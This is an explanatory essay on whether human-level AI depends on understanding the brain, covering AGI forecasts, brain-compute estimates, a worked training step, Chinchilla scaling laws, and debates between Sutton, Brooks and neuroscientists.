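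Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, treated the brain as a source of hints. In December 2009, he was working with theoretical neuroscientists in London when he published a forecast in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), with an average of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He did not name a test for whether AI had reached that level. He thought computing power would probably not be the obstacle, so the question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

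Legg was impressed by what neuroscientists knew about reinforcement learning (learning from reward and punishment). Brains rely on it, which suggested to him that it could be part of a working AGI design, although many people had told him it had nothing to do with AGI. Each such hint reduced the number of designs worth trying. But he called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack", and guessed that research on it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He expected deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) and several related methods to become powerful enough within ten years to fill the role of the cortex.

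Legg agreed with skeptics such as Linden and Novella that more data on the cortex's wiring would not be very enlightening by itself and that a useful theory of the cortex was a long way off. In 2011 he nevertheless gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His forecast has hardly changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives a 50% chance by 2028 to a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

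| Forecast | Brain's speed, operations per second | What its author wanted from the brain's design |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Almost nothing; programs would learn from examples |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Learning rules and the initial structure of the cortex |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁹ with every neuron in detail | The methods of several hundred regions |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³, depending on detail | All the relevant parts, but little theory of the whole |
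| Legg, 2009 | No estimate | Hints about which algorithms to try |

Of the writers who put a date on human-level AI, only Kurzweil made a forecast that depended on neuroscientists explaining most of the brain. Bostrom's forecast required only a few principles of how the brain works, and Moravec's and Legg's could have been right even if neuroscience had made no further progress.

### What AI researchers expected

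Five people who chose to publish on the subject are a poor sample of opinion. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports two polls that reached more people.

The first survey took place in 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. The organizers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of the 89 who answered, 25 said people already did or would within 25 years, while 45 said it would take at least a hundred years or never happen. Only 9 of 123 expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 25 years. Many AI researchers of Kurzweil's time were therefore as pessimistic about brain science as his critics, and even more pessimistic about AI.

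Müller and Bostrom ran the second poll themselves in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses, or 31%:

- 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 72 of 111 participants in two conferences on AGI
- 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI

The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Before estimating dates, respondents could select any number of research approaches that might contribute most to such a machine. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9%. Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience and integrated cognitive architectures (programs that combine memory, reasoning and other faculties in one design) each got 42.0%. Artificial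 neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3%, large datasets 35.5%, methods still completely unknown 32.5% and whole brain emulation 29.0%.

In the AGI group, 46% named emulation, compared with none of the most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between the groups. Expectations for emulation have not risen since, and the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect it in the near term.

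These answers give some support to the claim that people overrated brain science, because more respondents chose computational neuroscience than neural networks just as neural networks were taking off. But the gap is about two percentage points, and respondents chose an average of nearly five approaches each, so few can have thought that everything depended on one of them. Neural networks, data and fast hardware, the three ingredients of the ImageNet result, were each chosen by between 35% and 40% of respondents.

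The dates matter more for the brain-understanding objection. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people named and the years they gave, so those who named neuroscience did not expect the machine noticeably sooner or later than anyone else. Showing that neuroscience was too slow would have undermined only some respondents' reasons for a date near 2040. But the survey has obvious weaknesses. Two of the four groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organize, and about 30 people ticked a box stating that no method would ever contribute, although only 7 thought that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50%.

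### Birds and aircraft

The National Academy of Engineering wanted AI to learn from the brain, and Allen and Greaves doubted that it soon could, but both used flight as an analogy. AI researchers usually conclude from the history of flight that imitating nature was the mistake. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995) wrote in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and learned about aerodynamics.

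Wilbur Wright worked out how to keep a glider level after watching buzzards twist the tips of their wings. He and his brother Orville first relied on lift measurements by Otto Lilienthal, a German who had studied birds closely and built gliders with birdlike wings. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. They flew with an engine in 1903, years before physicists had a satisfactory theory of how a wing produces lift.

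The comparison refutes the idea that people can reproduce a natural ability only by copying the natural design. It also supports Legg's view that nature is a good place to look for hints. Its bearing on the theory requirement is less clear. Allen and Greaves could say that the Wrights needed aerodynamics and that AI still lacked its equivalent. A critic could answer that the Wrights had tables of measurements rather than a deep theory, and that the measurements were enough.

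The analogy with flight can't show that thinking resembles flying in the ways that matter. Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, and an engineer can measure the lift of a wing before building the rest of the aircraft. Intelligence has no single quantity like lift. An aeroplane also can't do everything a bird does, such as land on a twig or feed itself. The analogy would be encouraging if human-level AI were like matching one of a bird's abilities, but human-level AI is defined as being able to do most intellectual tasks, which is more like matching the whole bird.

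Flight also shows that existence proofs make weak forecasts. People could see from birds that heavy things can fly, but for many centuries they failed to do it themselves. By 1903 light petrol engines had arrived, among other changes, and Moravec expected cheap computers to play the same role in AI.

### A tenth of a second

In a conference talk in December 2014 Ilya Sutskever, one of the three makers of the ImageNet network, gave an existence proof that was much more specific. The argument goes like this:

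1. People can do some difficult things, such as recognizing a face, in about a tenth of a second.
2. Neurons are slow. If a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, there is time for only about ten of them to fire one after another.
3. So the brain must solve the problem in about ten steps, though an enormous number of neurons may work side by side at each step.
4. An artificial unit can do roughly what a neuron does in one step.
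5. So a network with ten layers, if it is large enough, can do whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second.

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had already reasoned from the speed of neurons, in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), that the brain carries out quick tasks in about a hundred steps. Sutskever used this limit on brains to predict what machines could do. His argument treats the brain as an existence proof and not a blueprint, since the only fact it takes from neuroscience is the speed of a neuron, and it uses nothing about which neurons connect to which or what they compute.

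The fourth step is the weakest. Loeb and many other neuroscientists insist that a neuron does far more than a simple unit. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, 2021) found that it took a network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of one detailed model of a cortical neuron. This raises the number of layers the argument requires but doesn't refute it. If each neuron takes eight layers to reproduce, the network needs 80 layers instead of ten, and by the end of 2015 researchers at Microsoft had trained one with 152.

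The conclusion also covers only the existence of suitable weights, not how to find them. Sutskever's confidence that training would find them came from separate evidence, namely experience with large networks and large sets of examples. Many mental tasks also take far longer than a tenth of a second. A person who spends an afternoon on a proof goes through hundreds of thousands of steps, keeping earlier results in mind and returning to them, and a single pass through ten layers doesn't model that process.

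To rebut this argument, a critic would have to show that nobody can find the weights without understanding how the brain recognizes faces. Saying that neuroscientists don't understand face recognition isn't enough, because the argument would hold even if they understood nothing about it.

### Counting the brain's operations

Estimating the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive is an old method. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, the mathematician I. J. Good tried it in 1970. He projected an intelligent machine for 1993, give or take ten years, based on an estimate of about 10¹² neurons and the trend towards smaller components.

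In his 2002 essay on the Turing test bet, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At Kurzweil's rate, a brain would take 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to perform that many calculations.

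This coincidence is striking, but we shouldn't conclude much from it, because the result depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power we use. The same training run equals more than 6,000 years of brain activity at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second, about six years at Bostrom's upper estimate, and 23 days at Kurzweil's figure for copying every neuron in detail.

The two kinds of operation also differ. Kurzweil counted one calculation each time a signal crosses a connection, while an operation in GPT-4's training is a single multiplication or addition, and nobody knows how many of those it takes to match what a synapse does. Evolution has also shaped a baby's brain before birth, so the baby doesn't start from random weights, and a count that begins at birth leaves this out. Finally, Kurzweil meant his number as the speed a machine would need to run a mind, not as the total computation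 needed to train one.

The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy after conversations with many neuroscientists. One of his methods resembles Kurzweil's but uses better numbers. Neurons fire about once a second or less on average, far less than the 200 times Kurzweil assumed, but the brain has more connections than he thought. Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

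Another of Carlsmith's methods sets an upper limit using the minimum energy physics requires to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that. Weighing all the methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does, and unlikely that the task would take more than 10²¹. He added the condition that someone has the right software, which might be very hard to create. Kurzweil's critics had never disputed the hardware, so they would have focused on the software.

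Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) tries to estimate when transformative AI will arrive from the brain's computing power. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is a different test from human-level AI. Cotra took 10¹⁵ operations a second as her central estimate for the brain and asked how much computation it would take to train a comparable machine. Her low estimate was the computation a brain performs during a human upbringing, 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ operations. Her high estimate was all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons first evolved, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave these estimates weights of about 5% and 10%. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for which she assumed a network with roughly the brain's computing power and worked out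 its training needs from experience with deep learning.

Cotra then forecast how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much companies would spend on one training run. According to the DeepMind paper, the resulting forecast had a median of 2052, with a 15% chance by 2036.

The estimate for evolution is the most relevant one to the dispute with Allen and Greaves. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of cognition, so a search of the same size, properly set up, could presumably produce human-level AI without anyone understanding the mind. But that search would take 10⁴¹ operations, several million billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, which is far beyond reach. The practical question is how much of the search engineers can avoid, and how.

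Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since about 2000, criticized the whole method in December 2021. He began with Moravec, who had estimated in an earlier book that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection was that brains and computer programs use their resources differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI must arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation a machine needs depends on its algorithms, and he thought a calculation about biology was no help in predicting when people would find good ones.

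Allen and Greaves would have agreed that algorithms were what was missing. Yudkowsky, though, didn't infer that human-level AI was far off, and his criticism would apply even if neuroscientists knew exactly how many operations the brain performs. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the method was more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. That seems a fair defence of Cotra's work, but the brain's computing power is only an upper limit on what a machine needs if engineers can find algorithms at least as efficient as the brain's.

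Later forecasts gave earlier dates and relied less on the brain. In 2022, Cotra moved her median up to about 2040. The following year, Tom Davidson arrived at 2043 by combining her estimates of training requirements with a model of growing investment in research. Also in 2023, Epoch AI tried to forecast without biology, using a method it called the direct approach, which includes no estimate of the brain's speed. It used measurements of how a language model's errors shrink with more training data and computation to estimate how much training it would take before a reader could no longer distinguish the model's writing from a person's. Its median was about 2033. By April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) described forecasting as focused on deep learning, with emulation as a separate route that has its own bottlenecks.

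## How training takes the place of design knowledge

Evolution produced human intelligence through a search that required no understanding of intelligence, but that search was far too large for anyone to repeat. People who build deep networks also rely mostly on a search. How much do they still need to know?

### What people choose and what training finds

The designers of a network don't work out the calculations it will perform. According to Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, they choose an architecture, an objective function and a learning rule. The architecture sets how many layers there are, how many units each layer has, and which units connect to which. The objective function is a formula that scores the network's answers. The learning rule determines how the weights change to improve the score. The designers also have to choose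 the data.

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) describes two networks that differ in most of these choices. Google's FaceNet recognizes people in photographs, and OpenAI's GPT-2, an early large language model, continues text it is given.

| Choice | FaceNet | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional network with 22 layers and 140 million parameters | Transformer with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters |
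| Objective | Give similar results for pictures of the same person and different results for different people | Predict the next word |
| Learning rule | Small steps calculated by backpropagation | Small steps calculated by backpropagation |
| Data | 200 million pictures of 8 million people | 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture.

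A few pages are enough to specify either network, apart from the data, and training finds the parameter values. FaceNet turns the 145,200 numbers in a small colour photograph into a list of 128 numbers. Nobody decided what any of the 128 should measure. Yet the network works for people whose faces were not in its training data, and it reaches 95% to 99% accuracy on standard tests.

The same design can produce different abilities if the data change. Hasson and colleagues point out that FaceNet would do worse on East Asian faces if it had trained only on Western ones, much as people have trouble with kinds of faces they rarely see. In their view, such networks succeed by interpolation, which means filling in the gaps between nearby examples. A network that has only fitted a set of points closely will be accurate between them but may be badly wrong outside their range, whereas someone who knows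 that the points lie on a parabola can predict others far beyond it. So training can replace a theory only for cases the data cover, which is one reason these networks need so many examples.

### One training step in numbers

A language model is trained to give a high probability to the word that comes next in its training text. Suppose the text contains "The cat sat on the mat", the network has processed the first five words, and its whole vocabulary is "mat", "roof" and "moon" (real models choose among many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words). Suppose also that the last layer receives a single number, 2, from the layers before it. The network multiplies this number by a separate weight for each word to get that word's score. With weights of 0.5 for "mat", 1 for "roof" and 0 for "moon", the scores are 1, 2 and 0.

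To turn the scores into probabilities, the network raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. For "mat", the right word, this gives 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 7.389 + 1) = 0.245, or 24.5%. "Roof" gets a higher probability, 66.5%.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right word, in this case −ln 0.245 = 1.41. A network that was certain of "mat" would have a loss of 0, and one that gave it a probability of 1% would have a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

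The next step is to find the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. For a weight in this last layer, it equals the word's probability minus its target (1 for the right word and 0 for the others), times the incoming number. For "mat" that is (0.245 − 1) × 2 = −1.51. The minus sign means that a larger weight would lower the loss. The learning rule then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small fraction of its gradient. If the fraction is a tenth, the results are:

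| Word | Weight before | Probability before | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 24.5% | 0.65 | 35.7% |
| roof | 1.00 | 66.5% | 0.87 | 55.0% |
| moon | 0.00 | 9.0% | −0.02 | 9.4% |

The loss has fallen from 1.41 to 1.03. "Moon" gains a little despite its lower weight because "roof" loses so much. Backpropagation also carries the calculation back through the earlier layers, so the number they pass on will no longer be exactly 2.

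A single training step does very little, but over billions of passages, training strengthens whatever helps to predict text, including spelling, grammar and facts. Hasson and colleagues write that GPT-2 could answer questions, summarize and translate, in some cases almost as well as people. They add that such models seem to pick up some syntax, although the training objective contains no rules of grammar.

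### The Chinchilla scaling law

By 2020 researchers knew that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as the network and its training data grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, turned this regularity into a formula that engineers could use to plan. They trained more than 400 networks at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to this equation:

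L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the average loss per token at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They estimated it at 1.69.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

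They then built a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With these values, Nᵃ is about 4,870 and Dᵇ is about 2,520, so the calculation is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A model would have this loss if it gave the right token a probability of about 14% every time. The equivalent probability for the ideal predictor is about 18%.

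DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99, worse than Chinchilla's because Gopher had too little data for its size. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Earlier research had recommended using a tenfold increase in computation to train a network 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that network size and data should grow in equal proportion.

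The returns also diminish steeply. Under the 2022 formula, halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes about 12 times as much data.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the constants were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed, and rounding had made the published formula less accurate.

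For Chinchilla, the new constants give a loss of 1.97, almost the same total as before, but only 0.075 of it comes from limited data. They also support the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows because a and b are nearly equal.

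For the dispute about brains, the formula's exact constants matter less than its use to engineers. DeepMind used it to choose the size of a network more than four times as large as any in its experiments, and correctly expected that network to beat Gopher, without knowing how any of these networks predicted a word. Allen and Greaves had expected progress in AI to depend on discoveries that arrive at irregular intervals, but here engineers could plan an improvement in advance. However, the formula does not predict which abilities come with a lower loss, and no theory guarantees that the curve will continue.

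Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is now dated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller network for longer, because smaller networks cost less to run.

Companies have also extended scaling beyond next-word prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, many models have also used extra computation at run time to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Engineers choose the problems and the reward but don't write the reasoning themselves.

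### Producing a thing and knowing how it works

People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. They knew a procedure that reliably produced beer, but they didn't know how fermentation works. Knowing how something works means being able to explain what its parts do and how they together produce its behaviour, well enough to predict what would happen if one of them changed.

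In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make much the same distinction between the instructions for making a network and the finished network. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, can define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and its makers can only point to these numbers when asked how it tells a cat from a dog.

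Lillicrap and Kording suspect there may be no short explanation. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, and any list brief enough to learn leaves out much of what a strong player uses. Recognizing objects may be more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and knows similar things about roughly 30,000 other categories. Nobody could deduce these facts from a theory of learning, because they have to come from the world.

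If this is right, perhaps nobody could meet Allen and Greaves's demand for an understanding of every facet of the brain. Kurzweil's plan to explain all the brain's regions in detail has the same problem. Scientists might still understand how a brain develops and learns, and Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists focus on that. They acknowledge that a brain might be easier to explain than an artificial network, for instance if it is more clearly divided into modules.

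Researchers can sometimes work out what training has found. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an effect called grokking, in which a network seems only to memorize its examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers in a circle, as on a clock face. It converted the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometry, a method nobody had given it. But this was a tiny network with one simple task, and the 2025 paper still calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", with a growing number of results and little agreement on how to fit them together.

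Theorists have also made progress in understanding how networks learn. *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020) describes simplified networks for which mathematicians can calculate the whole course of learning exactly. These networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, as children do. For example, they learn to tell animals from plants before they learn to tell roses from daisies. Engineers were already building networks before theorists understood this.

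### Evolution as a designer

Evolution produced eyes and brains without any understanding of how they work. Mutations change organisms' genes, organisms with helpful mutations tend to leave more offspring, and those mutations accumulate.

Hasson and colleagues call evolution a blind fitting process and think that brains and artificial networks learn in a similar way. In each case, many small adjustments fit a system to its surroundings, and people who study the result may mistake it for the product of elegant design principles. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* also compares learning to natural selection, based on simulations suggesting that a system can learn to see through this kind of fitting.

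Evolution's success counts against the claim that a theory is required, but Allen and Greaves could reply that engineers need one because they can't run a search as large as evolution's. Engineers have found ways to save time without a theory, however. Evolution tests a mutation in a living organism, while backpropagation calculates which direction to move every weight at once, using roughly twice the computation of running the network forward. Getting the same information by changing one weight at a time would take about a billion trials for a network with a billion weights.

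Training on text saves more time, because evolution had already shaped the brains of the people who wrote it. These shortcuts show that researchers can shorten the search without a theory of cognition, but not that training will reach human-level AI.

In his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil ruled out a simulated evolution because he agreed that it would get stuck in local minima, where every small change makes a system worse even though a much better solution exists further away. Training by small steps can get stuck too, and in small networks it often does. Saxe and colleagues show this with a simple logical task, "one or the other but not both". Networks with few units often stop learning while they still make errors, but large networks reliably find a solution. Adding units can therefore make the search easier as well as give the network more capacity.

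Saxe and colleagues are wary of taking the comparison with evolution too far. If brains are merely the result of blind fitting, and every explanation of them is a "just so" story, it isn't clear what hypotheses neuroscientists should test. This is a serious worry for neuroscience, but not a reason for engineers to stop training networks.

### Does a small genome mean a simple brain?

Kurzweil used the size of the genome as an argument against Allen in 2011, but he had already made that argument in his 2001 reply to Lanier. In 2001 he put the human genome at 800 million bytes, or about 23 million without repeated sequences, which was less than Microsoft Word. A description of the brain's 100 trillion connections would contain about a million times as much information as the genome, so the genome can't list them. Instead, he argued, it sets up processes that start out partly random and organize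 themselves as a person encounters the world. He concluded that the program behind the initial design is "not extreme in its complexity". His 2011 estimate for the brain's share of the genome is also close to 23 million bytes.

The uncompressed genome is about 750 million bytes, since it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four, which takes two bits. Lillicrap and Kording use the same upper limit. The compressed size is less certain. Lillicrap and Kording agree that the genome is hugely redundant, but they caution that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts contribute.

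Kurzweil's opponents in 2010 mostly attacked his inference from the genome to the brain. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers argued that a process can start with little information and gain more through later interactions, so the amount it starts with doesn't limit how complex it can become. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and announces how little information it takes to create operating systems and computer games.

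Novella argued in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also argued that repeated modules don't make the brain simple, because each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

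The genome also does nothing without a living cell. A gene can specify a protein with little information because chemistry determines how the protein folds and interacts with other molecules. To run the genome's "program," an engineer would have to simulate that chemistry or describe what it achieves in some other way, and that description might be much longer than 23 million bytes. By contrast, the 100 lines that define a network rely on software libraries and chips that engineers already have and understand.

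Even so, trained networks support part of Kurzweil's argument. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 billion bytes, far more than the program that defines and trains such a network. A short specification and a lot of data can therefore produce a complex, capable system.

Myers's comparison with a processor looks weaker now. He joked that nobody can buy the human operating system in a shop, and said that people would have to work hard to figure it out. In a neural network, the weights serve much of the function of software, and training finds them. Similarly, if most of the information in an adult brain comes from experience, an engineer may be able to supply experience instead of working out its effects.

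But a short specification can still be very hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 184 million possible files of 23 million bytes, and almost none would produce anything useful. Backpropagation and the transformer each take only a few pages to describe, yet the transformer was invented about thirty years after the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation.

Kurzweil's argument also gave him less reason to study the brain in such detail. If the initial design is small and learning supplies the rest, then much of what a detailed scan of an adult brain records comes from that person's learning. Lillicrap and Kording think the genome probably specifies the large-scale anatomy and recurring types of circuit, while learning probably determines exactly which neuron connects to which. An engineer who wanted to copy the brain's methods would mainly need its learning rules and starting structure,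 as Bostrom had proposed in 1998.

### Sutton, Brooks and the human contribution

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers have repeatedly put too much of their own knowledge into their programs. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more and more computation work best in the long run.

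Sutton gave several examples in which, he argued, built-in knowledge helped at first and later held progress back. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go programs improved in a similar way 20 years later, when researchers combined search with learning from games the programs played against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

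Sutton agrees with Allen and Greaves that the mind is extremely complicated, and calls its contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex". They inferred that AI would be slow to arrive, but he inferred that people should build methods that can discover those contents instead of trying to describe them. He mostly criticizes researchers who program in their own ideas of how they think. His criticism gives much less reason to ignore findings about how brains learn, since he wants people to build learning methods.

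The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that people still do much of the design work. For example, the designers of convolutional networks built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. If a network had to learn this, he wrote, training would need many orders of magnitude more computation. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in different kinds of light. Engineers might fix the problem with a larger set of labelled pictures, but Brooks called this "sleight of hand" because the people who make the set would then be supplying the knowledge instead.

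Later experiments with images support both Brooks and Sutton. In 2020 researchers at Google adapted the transformer to images, with much less built-in knowledge about them than a convolutional network has. It did somewhat worse than good convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on between 14 million and 300 million. Built-in knowledge reduced the amount of data needed, as Brooks would expect, but enough data made up for its absence, as Sutton would expect.

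Brooks also thought the rising cost of training was unsustainable, partly because chips were improving more slowly. So far, companies have kept paying it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took more than 30 times as much computation as training Chinchilla, which appeared a year earlier.

His main point is still correct, because people choose the architecture, the data and the training method, and poor choices can ruin the result. But this doesn't support the brain-understanding objection. Although some of these choices drew on neuroscience, much of the skill is knowing from experiment which designs train well, and someone can learn a lot about that without a theory of how people think.

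Sutton has become a critic of large language models, although their success could be taken as proof of his rule. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from what happens when they act. They use enormous amounts of computation, as he had recommended, but they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers addresses part of this criticism, though companies usually stop updating a model's weights before people start to use it.

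Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that keep learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two founders reject training on artificially generated data because they think the world is far more complex than any simulator, and that a system therefore has to keep revising what it has learned. Networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, which is a well-known obstacle to this approach. As a founder, Sutton is hopeful and calls the problem "totally curable", but a cure has not yet been demonstrated.

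Oak Lab aims to build a network with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses. Sutton thinks language models fall short because their makers rely too much on what people already know, and he does not blame a lack of knowledge about the brain.

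## What neuroscience contributed to deep learning

Before training can find a network's weights, people have to choose the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the data. If those choices came from brain research, engineers who seemed to do without knowledge of the brain were in fact relying on it. That would support the brain requirement, the claim that human-level AI cannot exist until people understand the brain. Researchers who know both fields well disagree about how much neuroscience influenced these choices.

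### Two accounts of the history

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues wrote in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that deep learning and reinforcement learning both "took root in ideas from neuroscience". They thought many newer methods did too, though their inventors hadn't always acknowledged it.

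They assume that a general intelligence could have a vast number of possible designs and that very few would work. The human brain is the only known design that works, so studying it should save engineers time. Brain research can suggest new algorithms and support existing ones. If a method performs poorly in machines but neuroscientists find that the brain relies on it, engineers have a reason to keep working on it.

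The assumption about rare designs looks less safe than it did in 2017. Convolutional networks and transformers differ greatly, yet both learn to label photographs well with enough data.

Five years later, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022) made an even stronger statement, calling neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. It said the seeds of the current AI revolution came mainly from people trying to understand how brains compute. Twenty-seven researchers wrote the paper, including the neuroscientists Anthony Zador and Konrad Kording and the deep learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They were also asking for investment in NeuroAI, research that joins neuroscience and AI, which gave them some reason to stress past successes.

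Samuel Gershman studies learning and the brain at Harvard, so he had no obvious reason to play those successes down. But in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) concluded that the brain had only loosely inspired AI researchers and that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. He argues, partly on philosophical grounds, that nobody can find the principles behind neural activity just by looking at recordings. Neuroscientists took their theory of efficient coding from Claude Shannon's information theory, their account of spatial vision from Fourier analysis, and their models of memory from statistical mechanics. Engineers borrowing from the brain also have to decide which of its countless details matter, and Gershman thinks this is impossible without already having an idea of the computation. Jonas and Kording came to a similar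 view after studying a chip.

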